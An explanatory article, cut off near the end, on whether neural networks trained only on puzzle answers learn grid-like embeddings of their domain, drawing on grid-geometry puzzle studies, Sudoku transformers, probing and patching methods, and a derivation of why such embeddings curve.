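# Do neural networks learn the geometry of their domain from solving structured tasks?

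## What does it mean for a network to learn the geometry of its domain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Many tasks for these networks involve things arranged in space, such as the squares of a game board, the cells of a Sudoku, or the points of a plane. Researchers often give the network labels for these things without coordinates, and train it only to produce correct answers. In several experiments, the trained network still represented the labels as vectors whose arrangement resembled the layout of the board or the structure of its rules. Why this happens and how much it reveals about how the network works are questions for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

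*Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on puzzles about figures on a square grid of 20 by 20 positions. The positions are numbered from 0 to 399, row by row, so that the position with coordinates [x, y] has the number x + 20y. Number 19 is at the end of one row and number 20 is at the start of the next, on the opposite side of the grid. The networks don't use the fact that these numbers are consecutive, because each number only selects one row of a table. The table has 400 rows of 128 numbers each, all random before training.

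Suppose that someone shuffles the 400 labels before training and rewrites every training example to match. An example that paired the labels 45, 42 and 64 with the answer 61 might now pair 203, 17 and 388 with the answer 94. Nothing of consequence changes. A random table with its rows in another order is still a random table, and the training procedure treats all rows alike, so the network ends up, apart from the luck of the random start, with the same vectors under different names. (The shuffle has to be the same throughout. With a fresh one for every puzzle, no label would keep its meaning from one puzzle to the next, and the examples would contain no grid to learn.)

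A grid that a researcher finds after training therefore cannot come from the order of the labels. It may be implicit in the training examples, favoured by the network's design, or produced by the analysis. As an example of design, a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, builds in adjacency by combining each pixel with its neighbours.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...". A single active input unit represented each of the 24 people, so in the input "all pairs of concepts are equally similar". After the network had trained on 100 of the 104 relations, one of the six internal units that represented people separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation,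 and a third tracked the branch of the family, although the examples mentioned neither generations nor branches. The network got all four held-out relations right in one run and three in another.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's likely explanation is that each relationship term, such as aunt or nephew, already determines the sex of the person in the answer, so the first person's sex adds no useful information. Training a network to produce answers teaches it the features of the domain that help it do so, which may not be the ones a human would list first.

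Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) asked in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* whether the layout of pixels could be recovered from statistics alone if every image had gone through the same unknown permutation. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so they converted the correlation ρ between each pair of pixels into a distance, √(−log |ρ|), and used an algorithm that looks for low-dimensional surfaces to place all the pixels on a plane. For images of 27 by 27 pixels, the typical error was 9.25 pixel widths with ten images, 1.68 with a hundred and 1.13 with two thousand. They measured these errors after rotating, scaling and mirroring the result to fit the true grid, since the method leaves all of that arbitrary. A learned geometry likewise consists of relations among vectors, and no particular direction has to mean "up". They did not train a network on a task, and brightness is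 much more direct evidence of nearness than the answer to a puzzle. The experiment does show that data can contain a layout that nobody has written down, and that a modest number of examples may be enough to extract it.

### From a label to an answer

A label's embedding is the row of numbers that represents it. It can be treated as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a 128-dimensional space. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Random 128-dimensional vectors with components scattered around zero are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is rarely more than 0.2 from zero. Embeddings are random at the start of training, so those of two adjacent positions are no more alike than those of two opposite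 corners.

The puzzles are constraint satisfaction problems, in which a solver must assign values to variables so that every rule holds. One rule that Mojžíšek and colleagues use is translation, written T(A, B, C, D), which requires the step from C to D to equal the step from A to B. If A is at [5, 2], B at [2, 2] and C at [4, 3], then D must be at [1, 3]. In the row-by-row numbering, these points are the labels 45, 42, 64 and 61 from the example above. Sudoku is also a constraint satisfaction problem. Its variables are the 81 cells, its values are the digits 1 to 9, and its rule is that each digit appears exactly once in every row, column and box.

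Mojžíšek and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic embeddings. The static embeddings are the 400 rows of the table, which training adjusts and which then stay the same for every puzzle. The unknown point D has no row yet, because the network has to find its position. In their main model, D starts as a random vector that the network updates repeatedly while solving the puzzle, and this changing vector is a dynamic embedding. To produce an answer, the network takes the dot product of the final vector with each static embedding and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. A grid among the static embeddings would therefore be a lasting property of the trained weights, while a figure among the dynamic embeddings would form as the network solves a particular puzzle.

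That main model is a graph neural network, which treats a puzzle as a set of linked nodes. Each point and each constraint has its own node, and each constraint is linked to the points it involves. In each round, linked nodes exchange vectors, and each node updates its own. No link joins a grid position to the one beside it, so the grid's adjacency is not built into the graph.

The other relevant architecture is the transformer, which current language models use. It receives the puzzle as a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A mechanism called attention carries information between positions. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on step-by-step records of Sudoku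 solving. Each possible placement, such as a 5 in the top left cell, is one of 729 tokens. As with the 400 grid labels, the form of the input doesn't indicate how the tokens are related.

### What "without supervision" means

Training needs a measure of error. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct output. This procedure is still the basis of the field. When the output is a choice among labels, the usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 400 positions has an error of ln 400, or about 6, and the error is zero if the network assigns all its probability to the correct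 position.

This formula includes only the probability of the correct label. If the network puts half its probability on the right position and half on a wrong one, the error is the same whether the wrong position is next to the right one or in the far corner of the grid.

Training therefore supervises only the answers, not the geometry. The training data contain the correct position for every unknown point, but no input, target or term of the error contains a coordinate, a distance or a list of neighbours. In the words of Mojžíšek and colleagues, the grid reaches the model "only indirectly through the constraints and their solutions". This is a weaker condition than "unsupervised learning", which usually means training with no correct answers at all. The indirect evidence can be ample, since every solved translation gives a little information about the grid.

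*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) formally defines a world model as a representation inside the network of the state of whatever produced its data, which a simple function can read off the network's internal vectors. Others use the term loosely, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also notes that it lacks a precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *learned* if no comparably simple function could read it off the input, and *emergent* if none could read it off the output. The second condition is relevant to grid puzzles. The network has to report the position of an unknown point, so it is unsurprising that the point's final vector identifies that position. But the output labels are as unordered as the input labels, so the output format does not require neighbouring positions to have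 similar vectors, and that arrangement needs an explanation.

### The board as drawn and the board as the rules define it

"The geometry of the domain" can mean the geometry of the board as a person would draw it, where cells are close if they are near each other on paper, or the geometry given by the rules, where cells are close if the rules connect them. The two largely agree in the grid puzzles of Mojžíšek and colleagues, because midpoints, reflections, translations and squares are all relations between positions in a plane.

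In Sudoku, the distance between two cells on the grid does not determine whether a rule links them. The first and last cells of the top row are as far apart as a row allows, yet a rule directly prevents them from holding the same digit. The cells at row 3, column 3 and row 4, column 4 touch at a corner, but no rule links them because they share no row, column or box. Swapping the first and third rows of any completed Sudoku also produces another valid one, so the rules do not depend on the order in which those rows appear. A network trained on Sudoku might therefore form vectors that look nothing like a 9 by 9 square and still capture everything about the cells that affects the answers. Kniazev and Fijalkow designed their analysis around this difference between the grid's layout and its rules.

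### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a network "learned the grid" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. One can check this by testing whether the embeddings with the highest cosine similarity to each position's embedding belong to the positions around it. UMAP plots bear mainly on this claim. UMAP is a nonlinear method that draws high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. It can bend and flatten a curved surface to do so, which makes local order easy to see but larger distances hard to interpret. Neighbours can have similar vectors even when the overall arrangement is quite disordered. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube keeps neighbouring points together but also makes two opposite edges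 meet.

A stronger claim is that the network preserves distances overall, so that positions far apart on the grid have vectors correspondingly far apart. One can test this by correlating the grid distance of each pair of positions with the distance between their vectors. A 20 by 20 grid has 79,800 such pairs. The usual picture for this claim comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the vectors onto the two or three directions in which they vary most. Because PCA is linear, it cannot unroll a curved sheet. The sheet stays curved or overlaps itself in the projection, and overlap can make distant positions look close.

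A third claim is that the coordinates can be read out linearly. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict some property from the network's internal vectors while the network's own weights stay fixed. For the column number, they look for a direction w and a constant b such that w·x + b is close to the true column for every embedding x. For a yes-or-no property f, such as whether a digit already appears in a certain row, Kniazev and Fijalkow fit P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

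Probes succeed rather easily in high dimensions. With 128 numbers per position and only 400 positions, a linear regression on random embeddings would on average explain about a third of the variation in the column numbers it was fitted to, so only positions withheld from the probe give a meaningful score. Even when a probe can recover the coordinates, distances between the vectors may not match distances on the grid, because the two directions that carry the coordinates may account for only a small part of the variation among the vectors, and the rest may be unrelated to the grid.

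The strongest claim is that the network uses the arrangement to compute its answers. Li and colleagues give a simple construction in which all the weaker claims hold but this one fails. An internal vector has two parts, one of which contains a perfect map of the domain, and all later layers read only the other part. A probe on the whole vector finds the map, even though the map has no effect on the network's answers.

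In patching, researchers test whether a network uses the information in an internal vector by changing that vector partway through a run, for example by moving it along a direction that a probe has found. They then let the run finish and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. Li and colleagues cite an early case, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. In a translation puzzle, researchers could shift the vector of point C by whatever amount represents one column and check whether the predicted position of D also moves by one column.

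A network can rely on a representation to varying degrees. Li and colleagues call a representation "causally complete" only if it determines the network's output by itself, and they expect to find this only in small artificial tasks, if anywhere. The sentiment neuron is not causally complete, because it influences the tone of the continuation but does not determine the next character. A network may also combine a map with rules of thumb that do not use it, in which case a successful intervention on the map explains only part of the network's behaviour.

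## What happens to the embeddings when a network learns to solve geometric puzzles?

Mojžíšek and colleagues built their puzzles from four rules about points on a grid. Each rule lets a solver work out one or two unknown points once it knows enough of the others.

| Rule | Meaning | Points a solver must know | Points that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, T(A, B, C, D) | The step from C to D equals the step from A to B | 3 | 1 |
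| Midpoint, M(A, B, C) | B is halfway between A and C | 2 | 1 |
| Reflection, R(A, B, C, D) | C and D are mirror images across the line through A and B | 3 | 1 |
| Square, S(A, B, C, D) | The points are the corners of a square, in a fixed order | 2 | 2 |

The square rule needs the fixed order because any line segment is a side of two squares, one to its left and one to its right. Another statement, P, gives the position of a known point.

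The worked example has eight points, A to H, and three rules, T(A, B, C, D), S(B, D, E, F) and S(B, F, G, H). Points A, B and C are known. The translation is the same as in the earlier example, so B is at [2, 2] and D is at [1, 3]. B and D are neighbouring corners of the first square, which puts E at [0, 2] and F at [1, 1]. B and F are neighbouring corners of the second square, which puts G at [2, 0] and H at [3, 1].

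A solver has to apply the rules in this order. At the start, B is the only known corner of either square, and a great many squares on the grid have a corner at B. A network that formed a perfect square from B, F, G and H before finding F would almost certainly put the square in the wrong place.

A program generated the puzzles. For each one, it randomly chose which rules depend on which, fixed just enough points to leave a single solution, and calculated the other points with Z3, a widely used constraint solver. It rejected figures too large for the grid and placed the rest at random positions on it.

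### How the network works through a puzzle

The graph neural network represents the example with eight point nodes and three rule nodes, each holding a vector of 128 numbers. The nodes for A, B and C take their vectors from rows 45, 42 and 64 of the embedding table and keep them unchanged. The nodes for the five unknown points and the three rules start with vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1.

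In the first step of each round, every rule node receives the vectors of its points, joined end to end in the order they appear in the rule. For the translation rule, this makes 4 × 128 = 512 numbers. An LSTM, a small network with a memory that lasts between rounds, combines them with the rule node's current vector to produce a new one. Each kind of rule has its own LSTM, so the two squares in the example use the same one. In the second step, the network adds up the vectors of the rules that contain each unknown point, and another LSTM, shared by all points, turns the sum into the point's new vector. D receives the sum of the vectors from the translation and the first square, while G receives only the vector from the second square.

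The network repeats this for 15 rounds. In the example, information about A can reach D in the first round, E and F in the second, and G and H in the third, which leaves 12 rounds for corrections.

The network uses the embedding table again to produce the answers. If W is the table and x is the final vector of an unknown point, the scores of the 400 positions are Wx. A position's score depends only on its embedding and on x, because this network doesn't add a learned constant, called a bias, to each score as many networks do.

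The same row is therefore an input to the LSTMs when a puzzle gives its position, and the target that the unknown point's vector has to match when its position is the answer. The table contains only 51,200 of the network's 1,498,112 adjustable numbers, and nearly all the rest are in the LSTMs, which are the same for every position on the grid. An LSTM can distinguish position 45 from position 203 only by their vectors, so the network's design guarantees that it uses the embeddings. It could do so without using their arrangement as a grid, because the vectors could serve as 400 arbitrary codes of 128 numbers each, with the LSTMs storing what to do for each combination.

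### How many puzzles the network solves

Mojžíšek and colleagues generated 300,000 puzzles and held out a tenth for validation. They estimate that a 20 by 20 grid allows up to 10²⁶ different puzzles with just two squares and two translations, so the network can't have done well by memorizing puzzles. They also made a harder test set of 30,000 puzzles, which have 14.2 rules on average, compared with 4.0 in training. The longest chain of dependent rules in each puzzle averages 7.0 steps, compared with 2.9 in training.

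| Puzzles | Rounds | Correct points | Completely correct puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 15 | 99.55% | 98.93% |
| Harder test | 15 | 96.07% | 76.74% |
| Harder test | 23 | 98.51% | 93.62% |
| Harder test, ten random starts | 23 | 99.02% | 95.37% |
| Harder test, best number of rounds for each puzzle | up to 50 | 99.04% | 96.14% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for complete validation puzzles is 98.1%. The last row is an upper bound, since choosing the best number of rounds for each puzzle requires knowing the answers.

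If errors were independent, a network that gets 96.07% of points correct would completely solve a puzzle with 14 unknown points only 57% of the time. The actual figure of 76.74% suggests that errors are concentrated in some of the puzzles. Chains of rules would have this effect, since an error early in a chain makes the points that depend on it wrong too. Accuracy does fall with the number of steps, from over 90% for points that take two or three to below 20% for those that take ten or more.

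Information needs at least ten rounds to travel along a chain of ten rules, which leaves few of the 15 rounds for corrections. This fits the large gain from eight extra rounds. Beyond about 25 rounds, accuracy declines because the network breaks more solved puzzles than it fixes. The number of rounds in training varied around 15 and never exceeded 25, so the decline begins near the largest number the network was trained on.

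Success also depended on the network's design and the amount of data. When the team replaced the LSTMs in the rule nodes with a simpler recurrent unit, no version exceeded 40% on the validation puzzles. In an earlier preprint by Mojžíšek and colleagues, a network trained on 70,000 examples got 98.4% of points right when the puzzles had only squares and translations, 89.5% with midpoints added, and 67.7% with all four rules.

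The transformer did much worse than the graph network, despite having 3.4 times as many parameters. It had one token for each grid position and predicted one unknown point at a time. It reached 90% accuracy only on a 10 by 10 grid with at most two rules. On a 20 by 20 grid with up to six rules, it got about 30% of points right, which is far above the 0.25% expected from random guessing but too low for a solver. Training it to write out the steps of a simple solver before answering raised this to about 50%.

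### The shape of the embedding table

Before training, the 400 rows of the table form a single round cloud under UMAP. During training, the cloud unfolds into a U-shaped surface and then a flat sheet. Lines between the embeddings of adjacent positions form a fairly regular mesh, which supports the weakest claim, that neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. The transformer's embeddings also form a grid-like mesh under UMAP, but the team could show this only for the 10 by 10 grid, where that model worked.

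The evidence for this claim is mostly visual. The paper does not report how many positions have their grid neighbours' embeddings as the most similar ones, though this share would be easy to calculate from the embedding table. A journal reviewer of the paper by Mojžíšek and colleagues objected that two-dimensional pictures lose most of the information in 128-dimensional vectors. The reviewer also suggested that the network had merely captured the fairly even spread of the training points over the grid, and asked what value the result had beyond this. This understates the result, because an even spread gives no reason for neighbours to end up side by side. It means only that each position occurs about equally often, which would still be true if the positions were shuffled.

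PCA instead shows a curved surface in three dimensions, like a cup or a bell, even at the end of training. After 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, the two leading components stand out, as they would for a nearly flat sheet. By epoch 200, most of the variation is spread over about five components.

Small pieces of the surface are much flatter than the whole. Mojžíšek and colleagues applied PCA separately to 4 by 4 blocks of positions from the corners and centre of the grid, and each block formed a small, orderly grid. They also tracked the flatness of 3 by 3 blocks, measured as the share of each block's variation that its first two principal components explain. Nine random points in 128 dimensions would score about a third, and nine points in a plane would score 1. Like the Earth's surface, the embeddings seem to be nearly flat locally but curved overall.

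Mojžíšek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the embeddings "organize themselves within a 2D subspace". A two-dimensional subspace is a flat plane through the origin. The PCA results rule this out, because vectors in such a plane would vary along at most two components. The phrase was already in the preprint, which showed the embeddings only with UMAP, and UMAP had flattened the surface. "A two-dimensional surface that curves through about five dimensions" would fit their evidence better. They also report in the preprint that PCA gave clearer pictures than UMAP for grids of 15 by 15 or smaller, so the surface may bend less there. A flat sheet would in any case have worked poorly with the output layer, since a position in its interior could at best tie for the highest score.

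The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that distances are preserved overall. On a cup, the straight line between two opposite points of the rim is shorter than the path along the surface, so some distances between far-apart positions must be distorted, though perhaps only mildly. The team did not correlate distances on the grid with distances between embeddings, and neither kind of picture can replace that calculation.

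The cup shape is compatible with the third claim, that the coordinates can be read out linearly. A grid painted on the inside of a shallow cup looks nearly flat from directly above, and a linear probe can recover a similarly flat grid by ignoring the direction in which the surface bends. The team did not fit a probe for the row or column, however, so this claim remains plausible but untested.

### Near misses

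When the network gets a point wrong, its answer is usually very close to the correct position. Mojžíšek and colleagues measured the errors in Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus the number of rows between two positions. For comparison, two positions picked at random on a 20 by 20 grid are 13.3 apart on average.

Cross-entropy does not directly reward near misses, so they probably come from the embedding table, because positions with similar rows get similar scores. If the vector of an unknown point is slightly off, the positions that might score higher than the correct one are those with the most similar embeddings. The near misses therefore lend some support to the weakest claim without relying on any drawing, and they suggest that the similarity between neighbours' embeddings affects the network's answers.

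They are weaker evidence of how the network arrives at the vector. Some near misses might also come from the puzzles themselves. The points of a small figure lie close together, so a network that mixed up two corners of a small square would be only slightly off. And if F is one column off in the worked example, a correct calculation from it puts G and H only slightly out of place.

### Starting from a finished grid

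If a grid arrangement helps the network to calculate, a network that starts with one should learn faster. To test this, the team replaced the random starting table with one made from the true coordinates. They began with a table V, whose first two columns contain each position's x and y and whose other 126 columns contain zeros. They then multiplied it by a random rotation Q to get the starting table W = VQ. The rotation mixes the two coordinates into all 128 numbers but leaves every distance unchanged. This table satisfied the first three claims perfectly at the start of training, but training could still change it.

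The network with the grid start reached 90% accuracy within 10 epochs, while the network with the random start needed almost 50. After 100 epochs the two performed equally well. The grid start also worked with a wider range of training settings. When trained on larger batches of puzzles, the network with the random start was still at around 90% accuracy after 200 epochs.

This result comes closest to supporting the strongest claim, that the network uses the arrangement to compute its answers. The LSTMs started with random weights in both cases, but they learned sooner when the table already contained a grid. Much of the training from a random start may therefore go into building the map. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two starting tables may also differ in other ways, such as vector length, and the study didn't test the same grid vectors with the positions shuffled. The comparison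 also concerns only learning, and the study includes no patching experiment to test whether a trained network uses the grid.

The grid start also helps to explain the bend. A reviewer for the journal had asked how the curvature differed between the two starts, and Mojžíšek and colleagues added a measurement in response. For each small neighbourhood of embeddings in the three-dimensional PCA picture, they divided the variation along the thinnest direction by the variation along the widest:

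κ = λ_min / (λ_max + ε)

Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the neighbourhood's covariance matrix, which measure variation along its principal directions. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A flat patch has a κ of zero. With the grid start, κ began near zero and rose during training to about the same level as with the random start.

This measure cannot distinguish a smoothly bent patch from a flat but rough one, since both have some thickness, and it uses only three of the roughly five dimensions that matter. But the cup shape in the PCA pictures suggests that at least part of the rise is real curvature. If so, training bends a table that started perfectly flat, and the curve does not come only from a random start. The two tables did not become identical, since after 200 epochs from the grid start, the two leading components were still more prominent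 than after a random start.

### How the figure forms while the network solves a puzzle

The results so far concern the static embeddings. To follow the dynamic ones, Mojžíšek and colleagues stopped the network after each round, found the static embedding closest to each unknown point's vector, and drew the point at that embedding's grid position.

The main illustration comes from a network for a 30 by 30 grid. The puzzle has two translations followed by two squares. The network placed the unknown point of the first translation, then that of the second, and then the corners of the squares. The squares began as irregular four-sided figures and became exact over several rounds. One square took shape before the other, which depended on it. Three other examples, with midpoints and reflections, developed similarly, though the researchers chose simple puzzles that would be easy to see.

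This method always puts a point somewhere on the grid, even if its vector is far from every static embedding. To see where the vectors themselves lie, the team plotted the static and dynamic embeddings together using UMAP. The unknown points start far from the sheet of grid positions and move into it within about five rounds. Lines drawn between the points of each rule then look more and more like the figure in the puzzle. The team scored these drawings with nine measures, including how equal the sides of a square are and how close its angles are to 90 degrees. It reports that the figures become more regular over the rounds.

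The last of these findings depends on UMAP. The paper notes that the analysis "would not work in original dimension or under PCA", so the right angles are a feature of the UMAP projection, and the vectors themselves need not form a square. Part of the result also follows from the other experiments. By the final round the network has usually found the right answers, so the vector of each unknown point must score highest with the correct static embedding. If UMAP places the static embeddings in a grid and each unknown point near its answer, the projection will contain the correct figure.

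In the intermediate rounds of these examples, the network moves the unknown points through positions that are nearly right before reaching the solution. It could have kept the points in some unrelated region and placed them only in the last round, or jumped from a random position to the exact one. The map therefore has meaning during solving as well as at the end. This makes the strongest claim more plausible but does not establish it, since the intermediate positions might be a by-product of the calculation.

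The vectors of the rule nodes are informative too. A small nonlinear classifier could identify the kind of rule from a node's vector with over 95% accuracy, which is unsurprising since each kind has its own LSTM. Within each kind, UMAP also showed smaller groups with a geometric meaning. Squares with sides parallel to the grid separated from diagonal ones, and reflections formed four groups by the direction of the axis. Other groups reflected how the program built the puzzles. Midpoint rules, for instance, split by whether the unknown point was the midpoint or an end. In the early rounds, a classifier could also tell with over 80% accuracy whether the current positions satisfied a rule. In later rounds, it increasingly predicted "satisfied" whether or not this was true.

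Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest that the network solves puzzles by something like continuous optimisation, in which a solver starts with a poor guess and repeatedly adjusts it to break fewer rules. The gradual improvement and the benefits of extra rounds and several random starts all fit this idea. However, they did not find a quantity that the network reduces from round to round, and they leave this to future work.

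*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), a companion study with several of the same authors, gives the idea some support in another domain. It examined a similar network on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that a logical formula holds. The variables' vectors start at random and gradually form two clusters, which correspond to the two values and give a nearly optimal assignment. The clusters formed even in networks trained only to predict whether a solution exists. The number of unsatisfied clauses, the parts of the formula that must each be true, falls quickly at first and then slowly, as in many optimisation methods. A domain with two values has almost no geometry, so the study is better evidence about the solving process than about whether networks learn the geometry of their domain.

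It is also unknown what the LSTMs calculate. A translation has an exact formula, D = C + B − A, and one reviewer of the paper by Mojžíšek and colleagues asked whether the network recovers such formulas or only imitates their results. The reviewer also recommended toning down the title and abstract, which they thought went further than the conclusion. If the embeddings lay on a flat sheet, the network could apply the formula to them directly. On a curved sheet, adding and subtracting the embeddings of A, B and C will generally miss the embedding of D, and the error grows with the distance between the points. The LSTMs would have to correct for the curvature or first convert the embeddings into something flatter. The published version lists the recovery of exact formulas among its open questions.

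### Related experiments since 2025

No one seems to have independently replicated the grid experiment yet. In the closest parallel, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had only an arbitrary label, such as c_1234, and the seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities, finding an angle, and deciding whether two line segments cross. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a PCA projection of the internal vectors looked like a world map.

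Park also compared networks each trained on a single task and found that their vectors had very different shapes. The angle task produced a two-dimensional surface, the distance task a tangle of threads, and the compass task separate fragments. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates in most cases, so the third claim can hold even when the vectors as a whole look nothing like a map. The vectors of networks trained on two or three tasks resembled one another much more, even when the networks had no task in common.

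The network learned four rules at once in the grid puzzles, so the sheet that Mojžíšek and colleagues found may be partly due to that mixture. They do not report what the embeddings look like after training on squares or translations alone. The answers to the grid puzzles also reveal less about the geometry than distances between cities do. Each answer is one of 400 unordered labels, whereas a distance is a number, and 769 is closer to 770 than to 20. In that respect, the grid result is more surprising than the city result.

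*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a related effect in networks that memorise which nodes of a graph are joined. The training data list the adjacent pairs, so the networks had some direct supervision of the geometry. Yet the nodes' embeddings also came to reflect the overall shape of the graph, beyond the individual pairs. Mojžíšek and colleagues used weight decay, which discourages large weights, and dropout, which discourages reliance on a few units. The effect in the graph networks appeared without either, which suggests that a geometric arrangement need not depend on them. With larger random starting values, the networks could store the same graph less geometrically, so solving the task does not by itself guarantee a geometric arrangement.

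## Why would training on answers alone arrange the embeddings as a grid?

The translation formula, D = C + B − A, applies to pairs of coordinates. In the worked example, it gives [4, 3] + [2, 2] − [5, 2] = [1, 3].

Suppose that the embeddings are linear in the coordinates, so that the position u = [x, y] has the vector e(u) = Mu + b, with the same matrix M and the same vector b for every position. Then

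e(C) + e(B) − e(A) = M(C + B − A) + b = e(D).

One linear map, which adds the vectors of B and C and subtracts that of A, therefore solves every translation on the grid.

Conversely, if this vector arithmetic gives the right answer for every translation, the embeddings must form a flat lattice, with no other assumptions about them. If B is immediately to the right of A on the grid, and D is immediately to the right of C, then e(D) − e(C) must equal e(B) − e(A). Every step to the right is therefore the same vector h. Similarly, every step to the next row is the same vector k, so the position [x, y] must have the embedding e([0, 0]) + xh + yk. The lattice may be stretched or slanted, since h and k can differ in length and need not be perpendicular.

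Midpoints and squares also have linear formulas. If B is the midpoint of A and C, then C = 2B − A. The third corner of a square is the second corner plus the first side rotated by 90 degrees, and rotation is a linear map. Reflection does not have a linear formula, because it requires dividing by the squared distance between the two points on the axis.

### Why a lookup table is not enough

A network could in principle store a separate answer for each triple (A, B, C). Along one axis, 5,340 of the 8,000 combinations of three coordinates give a fourth between 0 and 19. D is inside the grid only if this holds on both axes, which is true for 5,340² = 28,515,600 triples. The 270,000 training puzzles of Mojžíšek and colleagues have 4.0 rules on average, and 18.8% of the rules are translations, so the training set contains about 203,000 translations. Even if none of them repeats, they cover 0.7%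 of these triples.

The network probably has room to store those cases. Specifying one of 400 positions takes 8.6 bits, so 203,000 answers take about 1.8 million bits, little more than one bit for each of the network's 1.5 million adjustable numbers. But a lookup table has no entry for a triple that was not in the training data. New puzzles may repeat old cases more than 0.7% of the time, because the program rejected large figures. Even if the program drew all its translations from a tenth of the possible cases, the table would cover at most 7% of that tenth. The network got nearly all the unknown points right on the validation puzzles, so it must have learned something more general than a table.

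Many of the 28.5 million parallelograms are repeats, because the same parallelogram fits in many places on the grid and eight orderings of its corners satisfy the rule. Counting parallelograms that differ only in these ways as one leaves 72,861, far fewer than the translations in the training data. A network that treated such cases alike would have plenty of examples to learn from. If its embeddings form a lattice, it does this automatically for shifts, since e(B) − e(A) is the same vector wherever the step occurs.

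The algebra shows that a lattice would work, but other arrangements also let one formula cover all cases. For example, networks trained on addition with wrap-around often place the numbers on circles.

### Why the grid can't stay flat

The output layer is incompatible with a flat lattice. A position's score is w·x, where w is its embedding and x is the unknown point's final vector. If w is a weighted average of other embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A position can therefore score higher than every other only if its embedding is an extreme point, or corner, of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the embeddings.

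A flat rectangular grid has only four extreme points, its corners. In a 3 by 3 grid with coordinates −1, 0 and 1, the obvious final vector for picking the middle of the right-hand column, at (1, 0), is (1, 0), but it gives all three positions in that column a score of 1. Changing the vector to (1, 0.1) makes the corner at (1, 1) win. The centre always scores 0, and some other position always scores at least 0, so the centre can never win outright. On a 20 by 20 grid, the network could give a clear answer only when that answer was one of the four corners. Moving the whole plane away from the origin would not help, because it would change every score by the same amount.

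Bending the grid solves the problem. Lift each position u to (u, −|u|²/2), so that the centre stays where it is and the corners sink furthest. If the final vector is (t, 1), the score of u is

u·t − |u|²/2 = |t|²/2 − |u − t|²/2.

The first term on the right is the same for every position, so the highest score goes to the position nearest to t. For t = (1, 0), the scores on the small grid are:

| Position | Flat grid | Bent grid |
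|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 0 | −1/2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −3/2 |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |

Multiplying the final vector by 12 makes all these gaps twelve times larger, so a position that exactly matches t gets about 99% of the probability. A small error in t leads to a neighbouring position, which would explain the network's near misses.

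The lifted grid is a paraboloid, which is consistent with the cup shape in the PCA pictures. The cup can be shallow, because the scores stay the same if the third coordinate is divided by some factor and the last entry of the final vector is multiplied by it. A nearly flat table therefore requires very long final vectors, which may be why the table that started as a perfect flat grid became curved in training.

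The bend need not spoil the vector arithmetic either. The network only has to output (t, 1), not D's embedding. A linear map can calculate t from the two flat coordinates, and a constant supplies the 1. So it doesn't matter that, on the paraboloid, C + B − A misses D's embedding unless the two sides of the parallelogram are perpendicular. The same table can contain a flat lattice in two directions, used for calculating, and a bend in a third, used for choosing the answer.

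This derivation doesn't come from Mojžíšek and colleagues, and it shows what would work without establishing what their network does. It also excludes very little besides flat grids. In 128 dimensions, 400 random vectors are almost certain to be extreme points too, so the output layer explains why a grid would bend but not why the embeddings form a grid. A network with a learned bias for each position could also use the bias in place of the third coordinate and keep its embedding table flat.

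### Symmetry as the cause

Gradient descent, the usual training method, only reduces the error on the training examples, and a network could do that as well by memorising them as by learning a map. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, offer an explanation for why training goes beyond memorisation. They studied grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right early on but gets held-out examples right only much later, often abruptly.

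Their main network is a transformer with one layer and embeddings of 128 numbers. They trained it on three kinds of task, in all of which the items are arbitrary labels:

- In modular arithmetic, the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around, so that 112 + 1 = 0. The network learned six operations, including addition and multiplication, each from 30% of the possible pairs.
- In graph distance completion, the network received two nodes of a graph and predicted the length of the shortest path between them. The six graphs included a cycle of 64 nodes and a 7 by 7 lattice, and training covered 80% of the pairs.
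- In comparison, the items were people with two or three hidden attributes, such as age and height. The network judged statements like "John is older than Mary", and training covered 20% of them.

After training, the embeddings for modular addition formed circles under PCA. Those for the other tasks resembled the graph or the grid of attributes.

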